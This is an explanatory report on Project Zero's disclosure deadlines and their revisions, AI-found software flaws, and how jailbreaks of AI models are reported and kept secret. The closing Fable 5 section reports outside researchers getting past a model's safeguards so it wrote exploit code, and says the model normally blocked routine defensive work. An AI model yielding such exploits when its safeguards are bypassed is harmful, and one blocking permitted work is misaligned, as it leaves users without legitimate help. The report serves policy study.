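# Google Project Zero's 90-day disclosure deadline as a model for AI vulnerability disclosure

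## What is the 90-day deadline, and how did vendors' objections change it?

Project Zero, which Google announced in July 2014, is a team of Google security researchers who look for flaws in widely used software and hardware, including products Google does not make. When the team finds a flaw, it privately tells the vendor, meaning the company or open-source project responsible for the product, and sets a deadline. For most of the team's history the deadline was 90 days, and if the vendor had released no fix by then, Project Zero published the details anyway. People who study AI risk look to this rule because outsiders also find flaws in AI models and have to decide how long to keep quiet while the developer works on a response. These flaws include jailbreaks, which are inputs that get an AI model to give help its safeguards should refuse.

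In software security, a vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that an attacker can use to do something the system should prevent. A patch is an update that removes the flaw. In coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the vendor privately first and publishes later, at a time the two have agreed on or the finder has announced in advance. The period of secrecy before publication is called an embargo. Microsoft and Project Zero both use "coordinated disclosure" more narrowly, to mean that publication waits until the vendor has a fix. They disagreed largely about whether the vendor or the finder should choose the publication date.

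### Before the deadline

Security researchers had argued about when to disclose flaws for years before Project Zero existed. Google's *Rebooting Responsible Disclosure* (2010) described two approaches. Most researchers practiced "responsible disclosure", telling the vendor and usually waiting for a fix. Others practiced "full disclosure" and told everybody at once, reasoning that attackers might already be using the flaw and that publicity would speed up the fix. Google complained that vendors had begun invoking responsibility to delay fixes indefinitely, sometimes for years, while attackers found the same flaws with the same tools.

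Google proposed an upper limit of 60 days for critical flaws in widely deployed software. It also said that a deadline should depend on how hard the flaw is to fix, since a design error takes longer to correct than a simple memory bug. In a clarification that September, it denied that the 60-day limit was meant to punish slow vendors. It argued that after 60 days, users were better off knowing enough to protect themselves, for instance by switching off the affected service.

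Project Zero (2019) gave a similar account in its policy FAQ. Google's researchers had let vendors set the timing for over a decade, and many fixes took more than six months to appear, while some flaws were never fixed. The delays mattered because other people, possibly attackers, could find the same flaw independently. The team kept seeing evidence of such rediscovery, though it conceded that it could not know for sure when this had happened to a flaw it had reported. This is one company's recollection, offered in defence of its own policy and without a count of the late fixes, but critics of Microsoft outside Google remembered the period in much the same way.

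### How the deadline works

The founding announcement by Evans (2014) did not specify a 90-day deadline. Chris Evans, who led the team, promised to record every flaw in an external database, to report it to the vendor and to no third party, and to work with vendors on getting fixes to users "in a reasonable time". The 90-day deadline appeared in the team's reports of individual flaws. According to eWeek's *Google Disclosure of Windows 8.1 Flaw Raises Questions* (2015), the Project Zero researcher Ben Hawkes said the deadline had applied since the team formed in early 2014.

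A researcher first sends the vendor's security contact a notice of the deadline and a detailed technical description of the flaw, often with a proof of concept (code that demonstrates it). The Register's *Google unveils Windows 8.1 zero-day vuln* (2015) quoted the early wording, under which the report would "automatically become visible to the public" if 90 days passed without a broadly available patch. Until then, only the team can read the technical content of the entry in Project Zero's issue tracker. The team opens the entry after the vendor releases a patch, or at the deadline if the vendor hasn't released one. Entries opened at the deadline include any proof of concept and are labeled "Deadline-Exceeded".

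During the embargo, Project Zero by default declines requests for the report from other organisations affected by the flaw. It says that, in its experience, such sharing raises the risk of leaks, slows patches, and is done without consistent criteria for who receives the report. Google's product teams normally don't see reports on other companies' software early either, and flaws in Google's own Chrome and Android are subject to the same deadline.

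The 90-day figure had no special derivation. In February 2015 Google called it a middle-of-the-road choice and compared it with three other organisations' deadlines. CERT, a US centre that coordinates vulnerability reports, allowed 45 days, and Yahoo allowed 90. The Zero Day Initiative, a programme then run by HP that pays researchers for flaws and passes them to vendors, allowed 120.

For flaws that attackers are already using, the limit is seven days. Google's engineers argued for that limit in 2013, as Computerworld reported, before Project Zero existed. The reason, which Google still gives in its company-wide policy, is that attackers compromise more devices each day such a flaw stays secret and unpatched. Google accepts that a week may be too short for some vendors to update their products, but considers it long enough to publish advice, such as restricting access to a service or temporarily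 disabling it.

### The January 2015 dispute

The deadline drew wide attention on 30 December 2014, when Project Zero published a flaw in Windows 8.1 that it had reported to Microsoft on 30 September. The flaw could let someone already logged in to a machine run code with administrator privileges, and the published report included a working demonstration as both source code and a ready-to-run program. Commenters on the report immediately disagreed about its publication. One called automatic publication without any context "incredibly irresponsible", and another replied that secrecy helped nobody, since users who knew of the danger could take countermeasures.

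Microsoft protested publicly over the next case, another Windows flaw that a logged-in user might exploit to gain privileges. SecurityWeek's *Google Discloses New Unpatched Windows 8.1 Privilege Escalation Flaw* traced the correspondence. Project Zero reported the flaw in October. In November Microsoft said it planned a fix for February 2015 and asked for an extension, and Google answered that the deadline was "fixed for all vendors and bug classes and so cannot be extended". Microsoft then moved the fix up to Tuesday, January 13, its regular monthly patch day, but the 90 days ran out on Sunday the 11th. Google's next message in the thread was "Deadline exceeded - automatically derestricting", as reproduced in Naked Security's *Microsoft swings punch at Google* (2015).

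In Microsoft's *A Call for Better Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, Chris Betz, senior director of the company's Security Response Center, acknowledged that Google had kept to its announced timetable. But he wrote that the decision felt "less like principles and more like a 'gotcha'", and that customers might be the ones to suffer. He argued more generally that publishing before an update exists helps attackers more than customers, because the vast majority of customers take no defensive action of their own and depend on the vendor's update. Betz reported Microsoft's finding that attackers exploit almost none of the privately reported flaws before a fix comes out, but exploit flaws made public before a fix far more often. He also opposed a single timetable for all fixes, since changing an online service differs from changing an old platform on which tens of thousands of people have built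 applications.

Betz gave no figures for his comparison of attack rates, and two problems weaken it. Nobody can count attacks that go unnoticed, and some flaws become public early because attackers are already using them. His point that repairs differ is stronger. Google had made the same point in 2010, when it wanted deadlines to depend on the complexity of the fix, but Project Zero had since chosen a uniform deadline. Another Windows flaw soon showed the drawback of that uniformity. According to MakeUseOf's account of the bug report, Microsoft had planned a patch for January but postponed it to February after finding that it caused compatibility problems, and Project Zero published the flaw without waiting.

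Hawkes had already set out Google's defence when writing about the December flaw. He argued that a deadline gives vendors a fair amount of time while respecting users' right to understand the risks they face. It also stops vendors from withholding details indefinitely, so users can react and, as paying customers, press for a faster response. Project Zero later addressed the harm to users more directly. A typical report covers only one of the several flaws that a practical attack has to chain together. An attacker with the skill to supply the rest could usually have built a similar attack without the report, and would have other flaws to choose from. The team concluded that publishing a small number of unfixed flaws makes little short-term difference to what attackers can do. This argument depends on missed deadlines staying rare and on it staying difficult to turn a report into an attack.

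Commentators outside both companies were mostly unsympathetic to Microsoft, though several also had doubts about Google. In Errata Security's *A Call for Better Vulnerability Response* (2015), the researcher Robert Graham wrote that Microsoft had spent years dictating disclosure terms to the industry and had sometimes sat on bugs for years. Graham thought 90 days was too long. Graham was not neutral, having accused Microsoft of using threats to suppress Graham's earlier research, but also called Google's deadline "a nasty trick". According to Graham, Google could test and ship a change within 24 hours, while Microsoft needed three months and expensive manual testing, so an equal deadline was hardest on older vendors.

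In Naked Security, Paul Ducklin of the security firm Sophos found hypocrisy on both sides. Google's fixes for Android might reach the public source code in days but take months or years to reach people's phones, if they arrived at all, because handset makers controlled the updates. Ducklin found Microsoft's plea that a patch was imminent unconvincing because the company had just stopped giving the public advance notice of its fixes. Ducklin could see the appeal of a non-negotiable rule, and objected mainly to the ready-made demonstration code. The Zero Day Initiative supported Google more clearly. Its manager, Brian Gorenc, said in *Software Flaw Disclosure Deadlines Raise Vendor-Researcher Tensions* (Lemos, 2015) that nine years of the programme's own data showed vendors producing patches faster under deadlines, so it had cut its limit from 180 days to 120.

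In February 2015 Google relaxed the deadline in two ways. A deadline that fell on a weekend or a US public holiday would now move to the next working day. Google also added a 14-day grace period, which delayed publication until the patch was out if the vendor told Project Zero before day 90 that it would release the patch on a specific day within those 14 days. Project Zero later explained the change with the example of a vendor whose monthly release was due two days after the deadline, which matches Microsoft's complaint. The grace period would have helped Microsoft, but the weekend rule alone would have moved publication only to Monday the 12th. Google did not concede the principle that Betz had argued for. A vendor that could not name a date within the 14 days still faced publication on day 90, and the same announcement extended the 90-day policy to the rest of Google.

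### Exceptions and refusals to fix

Google had told Microsoft that the deadline could not be extended, but has since extended it several times. By July 2025, Project Zero listed ten exceptions among 2,103 reported issues, from five episodes. It allowed 145 days for an Apple flaw from 2016. For Spectre and Meltdown, processor design flaws that affected much of the computer industry, it allowed 216 days, the longest on the list. In 2023, it allowed between 136 and 174 days for four flaws in Samsung's Exynos modems that an attacker could exploit over the internet.

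The remaining four issues, from two episodes in 2020, were under the seven-day deadline because attackers were already using them. One got 23 days and the others 98, 98 and 101. Relative to the original limit, these were the largest extensions, and they went to the flaws for which Google considers delay most dangerous. Ten issues out of about two thousand is still a small number. Google's policy allows it to move a deadline in either direction in "extreme circumstances", and the team has said that the bar for any exception must stay extremely high. But it has published no test for what qualifies, and Google alone decides.

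A vendor may also reply that a reported bug is not a vulnerability, or that it cannot or will not fix the bug. Project Zero then publishes the report immediately instead of waiting for day 90, marks it "WontFix", and adds its own technical assessment of the vendor's response. The embargo exists to give vendors time for a fix, so if no fix is coming, the team treats the report as an ordinary bug that anyone may discuss. Microsoft replied this way about one of the Windows flaws of January 2015, concluding that it did not merit a security bulletin. Project Zero says the rule makes vendors assess its reports more carefully, because a hasty dismissal makes the details public. It adds that real disagreements over severity are rare.

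### The revisions of 2020, 2021 and 2025

Until the end of 2019, Project Zero published a report after 90 days or when the vendor fixed the flaw, whichever came first, and left the exact timing to the researcher. Some vendors objected that publishing soon after a fix harmed users who had not yet installed the patch. Some also found it hard to predict when the team would consider a flaw fixed, especially when they were dealing with more than one researcher. Tim Willis of Project Zero disputed the harm, arguing that attackers could already work out a flaw by studying its patch, but he still changed the timing for reports made from 1 January 2020. Project Zero would now publish every report on day 90, however early the fix, unless it and the vendor agreed on an earlier date. If a vendor released a patch on day 20, its users would have 70 days to install it before the details were published.

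Willis complained in turn that vendors too often blocked only the specific attack in a report without fixing its underlying cause, so attackers could revive it with small changes. Because vendors would get the full 90 days regardless of when they released a patch, they had no reason to rush out an incomplete one. If a fix still proved incomplete, Project Zero would add the new details to the existing report, which might already be public, without starting a new 90-day deadline.

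Contrary to expectations, Willis (2021) reported no significant shift after a year in how quickly vendors developed patches. Vendors also still worried that details would be published before most users had updated. The 2021 rule, 90+30, therefore separated the time for developing a patch from the time for users to install it. If a vendor released a patch within 90 days, Project Zero withheld the technical details until 30 days after the patch. For flaws under active attack, the periods were seven days and 30 days, with an optional three-day grace period. Any time a vendor used from a grace period came out of the 30 days.

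Two hypothetical bugs show how the successive rules differed. The vendor fixes bug A on day 47 and bug B on day 100. If the rule includes a grace period, the vendor promises before day 90 to fix bug B within it.

| Rule in force | Details of bug A become public | Details of bug B become public |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Day 47 or soon after | Day 90, ten days before the fix |
| 2015 | Day 47 or soon after | Day 100, once the patch is out |
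| 2020 | Day 90 | Day 100, the day of the fix |
| 2021 | Day 77 | By day 120 |

Users of bug A's product had little or no time to install the patch before publication under the first two rules, 43 days under the third and 30 under the fourth. The 2020 rule rewarded fast vendors most, but it gave users no time before publication if the vendor patched during the grace period. Under the 2021 rule, even bug B's users got 20 days. Project Zero's *90+30 policy* uses the same arithmetic as the table, with a patch on day 47 and publication on day 77.

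Willis admitted that 90+30 was a slight step back for anyone who wanted details quickly, including defenders who use them to test patches and detect attacks. Project Zero planned to start with periods that most vendors could meet and then shorten both. Willis thought it would likely move to 84 and 28 days in 2022, partly because multiples of seven keep deadlines off weekends. That reduction never happened, and 90+30 stayed in force for more than five years.

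The 2025 revision kept those periods and addressed a delay that a deadline on the original vendor could not shorten. Project Zero had been working on components such as chipsets and their drivers, which other manufacturers build into their products. Willis described an "upstream patch gap", the time between the component maker's fix and its inclusion in the product people use. This comes before the ordinary patch gap, the time users take to install a released fix. From 29 July 2025, on a trial basis, Project Zero announced the existence of each report within about a week of making it, so that downstream manufacturers would know to ask about it.

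The announcement named the vendor and product and gave the report date and deadline. One entry in Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency*, for example, records a report to Apple on 30 October 2026 about "macOS Frameworks", with a deadline of 28 January 2027. Project Zero argued that all complex software contains vulnerabilities, so knowing that someone has found one in a large component does little to help an attacker find it. Willis called the notice "an alert, not a blueprint for attackers". Willis did accept that vendors whose software goes straight to users would get unwelcome attention for flaws that only they could fix, with no downstream manufacturer to benefit, though these vendors now accounted for a minority of the team's reports.

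The rule changed again on 13 November 2026, when Silvanovich (2026) announced in *Policy and Disclosure* that Project Zero would publish every report a set number of days after making it, whether or not a fix existed. Project Zero would shorten this period from 90 days to 30 by 2028.

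## Did the deadline get vulnerabilities fixed, and why is it being shortened?

Before Project Zero published the details, vendors had fixed most of the flaws it reported. As of 29 July 2025, Project Zero counted 2,131 issues with a 90-day deadline that were either fixed or still open, and it had published 95 of them without a patch. By its count, vendors met the deadline 95.5% of the time. That count excludes reports that vendors declined to fix and treats fixes made during the 14-day grace period as on time.

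Of the 1,927 issues since the grace period began in February 2015, vendors fixed 1,629 (84.5%) within 90 days and another 238 during the two-week grace period. Together these make up the 96.9% that Project Zero reports for the period. The other 60 issues were disclosed without a patch. Subtracting these figures from the overall totals shows that 35 of 204 issues (about 17%) were unfixed at day 90 before the grace period existed, compared with 15.5% since. Vendors missed the 90-day mark almost as often as before, and most of the improvement in the published rate comes from the grace period.

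Schoen, also of Project Zero, measured how long the fixes took, using 346 fixed bugs that the team had reported between 2019 and 2021.

| Vendor | Mean days to fix | Fixed by day 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Linux | 25 | 24 of 25 |
| Google | 44 | 53 of 56 |
| Apple | 69 | 73 of 84 |
| Microsoft | 83 | 61 of 80 |
| All vendors | 61 | 294 of 346 |

Schoen suspected that Microsoft's monthly patch day explained much of its slowness. Across all vendors, the mean time to fix fell from 67 days for bugs reported in 2019 to 54 in 2020 and 52 in 2021. Vendors overran the deadline and grace period only once in 2021. About two-thirds of the fall in the mean comes from a mixed group of smaller vendors, whose own mean dropped from 63 days to 29. Schoen conceded that this group's improvement might reflect a change in what the team chose to study. The means also cover only bugs that vendors had already fixed, which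 makes the 2021 figure too low because that year's slowest fixes were still to come.

### Did the deadline cause the fixes?

Project Zero set the same deadline for every vendor, so there is no control group to show how quickly vendors would have fixed bugs without the deadline. Its best before-and-after evidence comes from two unnamed vendors. One responded 40% faster to bugs in the same product over seven years, and the other doubled the frequency of its security updates. Two favourable cases among dozens of vendors are weak evidence, and patching may have sped up across the industry for other reasons, such as vendors learning from one another, as Schoen suggested.

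Project Zero acknowledges that some vendors have handled its reports ahead of others that carried no deadline. This is some evidence that the threat of publication works, although the team's reputation for reliable reports could also explain the priority. But if engineers postpone other fixes to meet Project Zero's deadline, users may be no safer overall. The team responds that more researchers should set deadlines, so that vendors would have to expand their capacity to fix flaws and rank them by impact.

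Academic research on whether disclosure gets vulnerabilities fixed began a decade before Project Zero. In *Impact of Vulnerability Disclosure and Patch Availability*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2004) set out to test how disclosure affects vendors' tendency to release patches and attackers' tendency to exploit flaws. Four of them, including Arora and Krishnan, also released data on flaws from 2001 to 2003 in the US National Vulnerability Database. The blog Shape of Code (2016) plotted how long those flaws stayed unpatched, and the curves went against the popular belief that publicity makes vendors patch faster.

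Such a plot can't settle the question, because finders may publish different kinds of flaws from those they report privately. It also compares public flaws with private ones, so it would miss the effect of Project Zero's threat to publish a flaw that is still private. That threat could lead even a vendor that never misses a deadline to fix flaws sooner. The deadline probably did speed up fixes for the flaws Project Zero reported, but nobody has measured by how much, or whether other flaws waited longer as a result.

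### The cost of publishing an unpatched flaw

The threat of publication works only if Project Zero sometimes publishes a flaw before it is patched, which leaves users exposed until the patch arrives. The team argues that its reports give capable attackers little they don't already have. It adds that a patch usually follows soon after a missed deadline, and that attackers run a growing risk of detection once a flaw is public. It has also seen no substantial difference in how often opportunistic attackers reuse reports published at the deadline and reports published after a patch, though it gives no counts.

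Project Zero concedes that some attackers wait for public material, including people who build exploit kits (ready-made packages of attacks). These attackers prefer flaws that need little further work, such as design and logic errors. For those flaws, the team's defence is much weaker, and Microsoft's 2015 objection that most customers can do nothing until the update arrives applies fully. Project Zero has also rarely published flaws before they were patched, with 95 cases in about 11 years, but a shorter deadline will make such cases more common unless vendors release patches faster.

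### Rediscovery

Disclosure deadlines are urgent mainly because someone else may find the same flaw. Project Zero accepts that a vendor can fix a flaw without hurry if only the vendor and the finder know about it.

The benefit of a faster fix depends heavily on how likely outsiders are to find the same flaw. Suppose they have a 5% chance of finding it within 90 days, at a constant rate. Their chance within 30 days is then about 1.7%, so a fix on day 30 instead of day 90 lowers the risk to users by roughly 3 percentage points. If the 90-day chance is 50%, the 30-day chance is about 21%, and the same faster fix lowers the risk by about 29 points. The harm from publishing unfinished work early could easily outweigh the gain in the first case, but a long embargo gives users little protection in the second.

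In 2017, RAND, a US research organisation, and a separate team of Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris each published estimates of how often different people independently find the same vulnerability. Both predate large-scale searching by AI models, so they are a poor guide to the rate now.

When announcing the shorter deadline, Silvanovich argued that AI had made attackers faster at finding and exploiting flaws and had made it more likely that several parties would find the same one. The first claim has good support. According to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), language models found under 20% of the flaws in CyberGym, an academic benchmark, at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026.

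There is less evidence that rediscovery is becoming more common. Silvanovich gave no rate, and Anthropic has said that it sees rediscovery rising but also gave no figures. There are documented cases, however. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise, and OpenAI has a five-stage response* (Zorz, 2026) describes two flaws in PHP, a language that runs many websites. The security firm Calif found one with an OpenAI model, and another firm, Wiz, independently found both.

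VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports a larger number. VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, tracks the public ledger where Anthropic records flaws its models find in open-source software. Between 8 September and 2 November 2026, the number of entries marked as duplicates rose from 2 to 1,670. VulnCheck's Patrick Garrity attributed the increase to other people finding and fixing the flaws while Anthropic's reports waited. The increase doesn't give a reliable rate, though, because Anthropic updates the ledger in occasional large batches and some duplicates could be repeated findings by its own models.

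VulnCheck's data also give a reason to doubt the danger. Of 442 catalogued vulnerabilities that VulnCheck credits Anthropic with finding, it knows of only two that attackers have exploited. Attackers may have exploited others unnoticed, but so far there is little sign that they are exploiting these vulnerabilities quickly.

### Why the time after a patch matters less

Silvanovich argued that the 90+30 policy's 30-day delay after a patch had lost its purpose, because attackers can use AI to work out a flaw from its patch almost at once. Silvanovich called treating the time from patch to exploitation as zero "a reasonable, though imperfect, model of attacker behavior". Secrecy during those 30 days could give users a false sense of safety.

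According to Schoen's figures for 75 bugs in open-source browsers (Chrome, Firefox and WebKit, the engine of Apple's Safari), developers took an average of 8.8 days to put a fix in the public source code and another 37.3 days to release it to users. For WebKit, the second stage took 61 days. During that time, an attacker who reads the source code could attack people who have no update to install. The figures also suggest that vendors could save time in the release stage, since writing the fix took less than a fifth of the total.

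The new policy is also meant to reduce administrative work. Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year. Under the old rule, its researchers often exchanged several messages with a vendor to agree on whether one bug was fixed, and they had to decide who qualified for a grace period. Silvanovich wanted a policy that both sides could automate.

### Full X

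The replacement is called "Full X", where X is the number of days between report and publication. X has been 90 since 13 November 2026 and will fall to 60 on 2 February 2027 and 30 on 3 January 2028. The new policy removes the grace period. Google's separate seven-day rule still applies to flaws under active attack, and Project Zero may publish early if the vendor asks or if someone else has already made the details public. It will still make rare exceptions, as it did for Spectre and Meltdown.

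The two hypothetical bugs from the previous section, fixed on day 47 and day 100, show what changes if vendors don't fix bugs any faster.

| Rule | Bug A's details become public | Bug B's details become public |
|---|---|---|
| 90+30 | 30 days after the patch | Up to 20 days after the patch |
| Full 90 | 43 days after the patch | 10 days before the patch |
| Full 60 | 13 days after the patch | 40 days before the patch |
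| Full 30 | 17 days before the patch | 70 days before the patch |

Full 90 is more lenient than 90+30 for a vendor that patches early, but Full 30 is much stricter. Of the four large vendors in Schoen's table, only Linux took less than 30 days on average to fix a bug, and Microsoft's average would have to fall by almost two-thirds to reach 30 days.

Project Zero will still track whether a bug is fixed, but the disclosure date no longer depends on it. This reduces negotiation, and Project Zero no longer has to decide whether a partial measure, such as temporarily switching off the vulnerable code, counts as a fix. Silvanovich expects vendors to use such measures more often.

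The policy also ignores severity, on the grounds that severity affects how much damage a flaw can do but not how likely attackers are to find it. This reasoning is incomplete because the harm from publishing an unfixed flaw also depends on the damage it can do, so a policy could reasonably treat a catastrophic flaw differently from a modest one. Ignoring severity matters less for Project Zero than it would elsewhere, because the team reports only flaws with substantial, demonstrated impact. Silvanovich accepts that vendors may treat poorer reports differently.

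Project Zero consulted the vendors that receive most of its reports, and their objections explain the gradual schedule. They worried most that an immediate cut would expose unfixed flaws to attackers while vendors were still improving their processes. They also feared that engineers would put Project Zero's reports ahead of more severe flaws from other sources, and that vendors with no hope of meeting the deadline would stop trying. Silvanovich agreed that delay still had some short-term benefit. The schedule gives vendors time to prepare, but the 30-day rule takes effect in 2028 whether or not they have become faster.

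### Deadlines at AI companies

Anthropic reached a similar conclusion three days later about the flaws its models find in other people's software. *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) replaces the company's 90-day limit with 30 days for high- or critical-severity flaws and 45 days for the rest, starting with reports made on 1 January 2027. Anthropic argues that 90 days made sense when a flaw could stay private for months, and that AI can now help write fixes as well as find bugs.

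Anthropic's rule is more flexible than Full X. Anthropic considers severity and will negotiate a longer period for flaws that need a change to a technical standard or affect software that is hard to update, such as critical infrastructure. It also waits 30 days after a patch before sharing full details, keeping the delay that Silvanovich considers obsolete. If a vendor fixes a flaw on day 20, Project Zero would publish on day 30 under Full 30, while Anthropic would publish on day 50.

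Project Zero's threat to publish is credible largely because it publishes on the announced day. Anthropic has enforced its deadline less strictly. It acknowledged that some high- and critical-severity reports had passed its existing 90-day deadline without publication, and it gave the maintainers of the affected software another 30 days.

OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) left disclosure timelines "open-ended by default" because the company expected its models to find complex bugs that would need longer collaboration. OpenAI kept the right to publish when it judges that the public interest requires it. In October 2026, Zorz reported, OpenAI proposed a five-stage process for critical flaws in widely used software and was still asking maintainers and researchers how long disclosure windows should be.

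Under that process, maintainers first build and test a fix. Selected distributors, hosting providers and security firms then get advance notice so they can prepare, followed by governments and a larger group of operators. Project Zero normally refuses to share reports in this way because they might leak. OpenAI recognises the same risk, and would revisit the timetable if a flaw leaked, attackers began using it or work on the fix stalled.

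### The burden on open-source maintainers

Shorter deadlines depend on somebody having time to write the fix. Many flaws found by AI are in open-source software, where the maintainers may be volunteers, and the number of reports has grown much faster than the number of patches. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had sent 5,087 reports to 680 open-source projects. Maintainers had responded to 3,635 of them and released patches for 629, about one in eight of the reports sent (Anthropic, 2026).

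Garrity counted fewer fixes than Anthropic's 629. The ledger showed 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to maintainers but that had no fix on record, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). (Project Glasswing is Anthropic's programme for finding flaws in important software with its strongest models.) *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) found that the counts differ because they define a fix differently. The 217 are ledger entries with the status "fixed", while the 629 include patches from maintainers who never answered the report.

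Neither count shows how many fixes are late. According to *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), the ledger listed 2,096 reported flaws awaiting a fix in early September. More than half of November's backlog therefore seems to have been reported in the preceding two months, too recently to have missed a 90-day deadline. Much of it would already be overdue under a 30-day deadline.

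Some reports in the backlog are also mistaken. Anthropic sent 3,225 reports directly to maintainers without review by an outside security firm, and warns that these may include false positives. Some projects had asked for unreviewed findings. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the first 34 that the project published, 19 were not vulnerabilities, six were low severity and nine still awaited assessment. Anthropic exempts findings without human review from its new deadlines, and says it agrees on a manageable pace with a project before sending it large numbers of reports. It also includes a proposed patch where possible.

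Maintainers disagree about whether secrecy is still worth the effort. In April 2026 Jeremy Stanley, who handles vulnerability reports for several open-source projects, described "a seemingly unending deluge" of AI-assisted reports on a security mailing list. Stanley was tempted to assume that anyone could rediscover flaws found with AI, and to stop working on them under embargo. Dahlman (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, replied that a flaw a small model can find on a desktop computer is easy to rediscover, but one that took tens of thousands of dollars of computing to find may not be.

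Dahlman also argued that AI speeds up reporting more than repair, and that dropping the embargo would only add interruptions for people who already can't keep up. According to Cornelißen, the curl project nevertheless dropped the embargo for low- and medium-severity flaws on 26 October 2026 and now accepts those reports only in public, citing an "avalanche" of submissions.

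## How are flaws in AI models reported, and what has been proposed?

Software disclosure rules cover vulnerabilities, but many AI model failures don't meet the usual definition of one. The CVE program, which catalogues publicly known vulnerabilities, requires a weakness that someone can exploit to harm a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability. A hiring model biased against women could do serious damage without meeting that definition. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) therefore proposed a process for reporting "flaws", defined as any unexpected model behaviour outside the stated intent and scope of the model's design. The term can include biased output and jailbreaks as well as conventional security holes.

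Cattell and colleagues also argued that AI flaws are harder to verify and repair. People expect a spam filter to miss some messages, so a report of one missed message is much less useful than a report of a repeatable way past the filter. To repair a flaw, the developer may have to retrain the model or narrow its stated purpose. People who use a model over the internet often can't see which version they're using, and can't reproduce a flaw once the developer has changed the model.

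Under Coordinated Flaw Disclosure, the developer first publishes an extended model card that describes the system's purpose and limits, including known problems that the developer can't or won't fix in the next year. The developer of an image generator might promise pictures that are safe for children and free of demographic bias. A finder then submits inputs and outputs that seem to break such a promise. If the developer rejects the report because the behaviour is out of scope or the examples are unrepresentative, the finder can appeal to an independent panel, which can examine confidential data that the developer won't show the finder. When a software vendor rejects a report, by contrast, the finder's main recourse is to publish, as Project Zero does with its "WontFix" reports.

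This design is weak because developers write their own cards. Cattell and colleagues noted that Meta's Llama 2 had an extensive card while the French company Mistral's base model had a sparse one, which gives someone who finds a flaw little to hold Mistral to. As a partial remedy, they proposed a "common use" clause that would bring a use into scope once enough people had adopted it, but they did not specify how many.

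They planned a trial of the process at the 2024 DEF CON hacker conference, with model cards, statistically supported reports and a panel for disputes. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) concluded in *FLARE-AI* that the event showed that structured outside testing is feasible at scale. But the developers had agreed to take part, so the event was a poor test of what happens when a developer doesn't cooperate.

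### Reporting channels in 2026

Outside such trials, the finder of an AI flaw must work out which of many channels accepts it. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems run or proposed by AI developers, security organisations and incident databases. Only three allowed anonymous reports, and the forms had between seven and 53 fields. Many of the AI researchers they spoke to didn't know that the developers' channels existed. Only Google and CERT, the US coordination centre, asked on their forms whether the finder had published the flaw or planned to. With the other forms, a developer would learn of a finder's deadline only if the finder volunteered it.

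Anthropic has separate channels for different kinds of flaw. The rules of its general security bounty, updated in May 2026, exclude jailbreaks and direct people who find them to an email address. The bounty accepts flaws in infrastructure and code, and Anthropic promises to acknowledge those reports within three business days. It supports researchers' right to publish, but asks them to reveal nothing until it has given written confirmation, and sets no deadline for giving it. Anthropic holds other organisations to a deadline when its models find flaws in their software, but that policy, *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, generally excludes reports that outsiders make to Anthropic.

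Jailbreaks that could help someone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons have their own bounty programs at Anthropic and OpenAI. In 2025, Anthropic asked researchers to look for universal jailbreaks, which work across many harmful requests, in safety classifiers that it had not yet deployed publicly. (A safety classifier is a separate AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks dangerous ones.)

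*AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both require researchers to be accepted into their programs and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's terms forbid disclosing even resolved jailbreaks outside the program "without express consent". OpenAI's non-disclosure terms cover all prompts, completions, findings and communications.

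These agreements exist because a published jailbreak could help someone build a weapon before the developer blocks it. But unlike Project Zero's embargo, they have no end date. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that permanent secrecy protects the developer's reputation more than the public. They add that the terms leave it unclear whether a finder may warn a second developer whose model has the same weakness. Both test AI models and have dealt with these programs as finders, so they have an interest in better terms, but the wording they quote supports their complaint.

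They also claim that researchers outside the programs have nowhere safe to report a weapons-related jailbreak. This is slightly too strong, because Anthropic lists an email address for reporting jailbreaks. Email is still a poor channel, however, because it gives finders no way to report anonymously and stay in contact while the developer works on a fix, as Longpre and Appel pointed out in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*.

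Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability programs. Google says that fixing such problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", and it relies on feedback tools inside its products instead. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried those tools and found no way to describe a jailbreak method or track a response. They also dispute Google's reason, because some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Both sides may be right, since a developer might block one known technique quickly and still need years to make a model resistant to new ones. Google does accept some related reports, and Longpre and colleagues found that its program covered three of the four types of prompt attack it defines.

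### The Fable 5 dispute

In June 2026, a disagreement over one jailbreak took a leading AI model offline for almost three weeks. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June and had given only a small group of trusted partners access to Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify several software vulnerabilities. The model also wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

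The US government learned of Amazon's report and on 12 June issued an export control directive that barred foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using the two models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. According to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), by the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), the government had never before used these powers to restrict an AI model.

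According to CNAS, the administration stressed that the report came from a "highly credible trusted partner", and it acted when Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access. Anthropic called it a potential "narrow, non-universal jailbreak" and said it had received only verbal evidence. After reviewing the report, Anthropic said that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could produce the same exploit demonstration. It concluded that the technique had only made Fable 5 do routine defensive work that the model normally blocked as a precaution.

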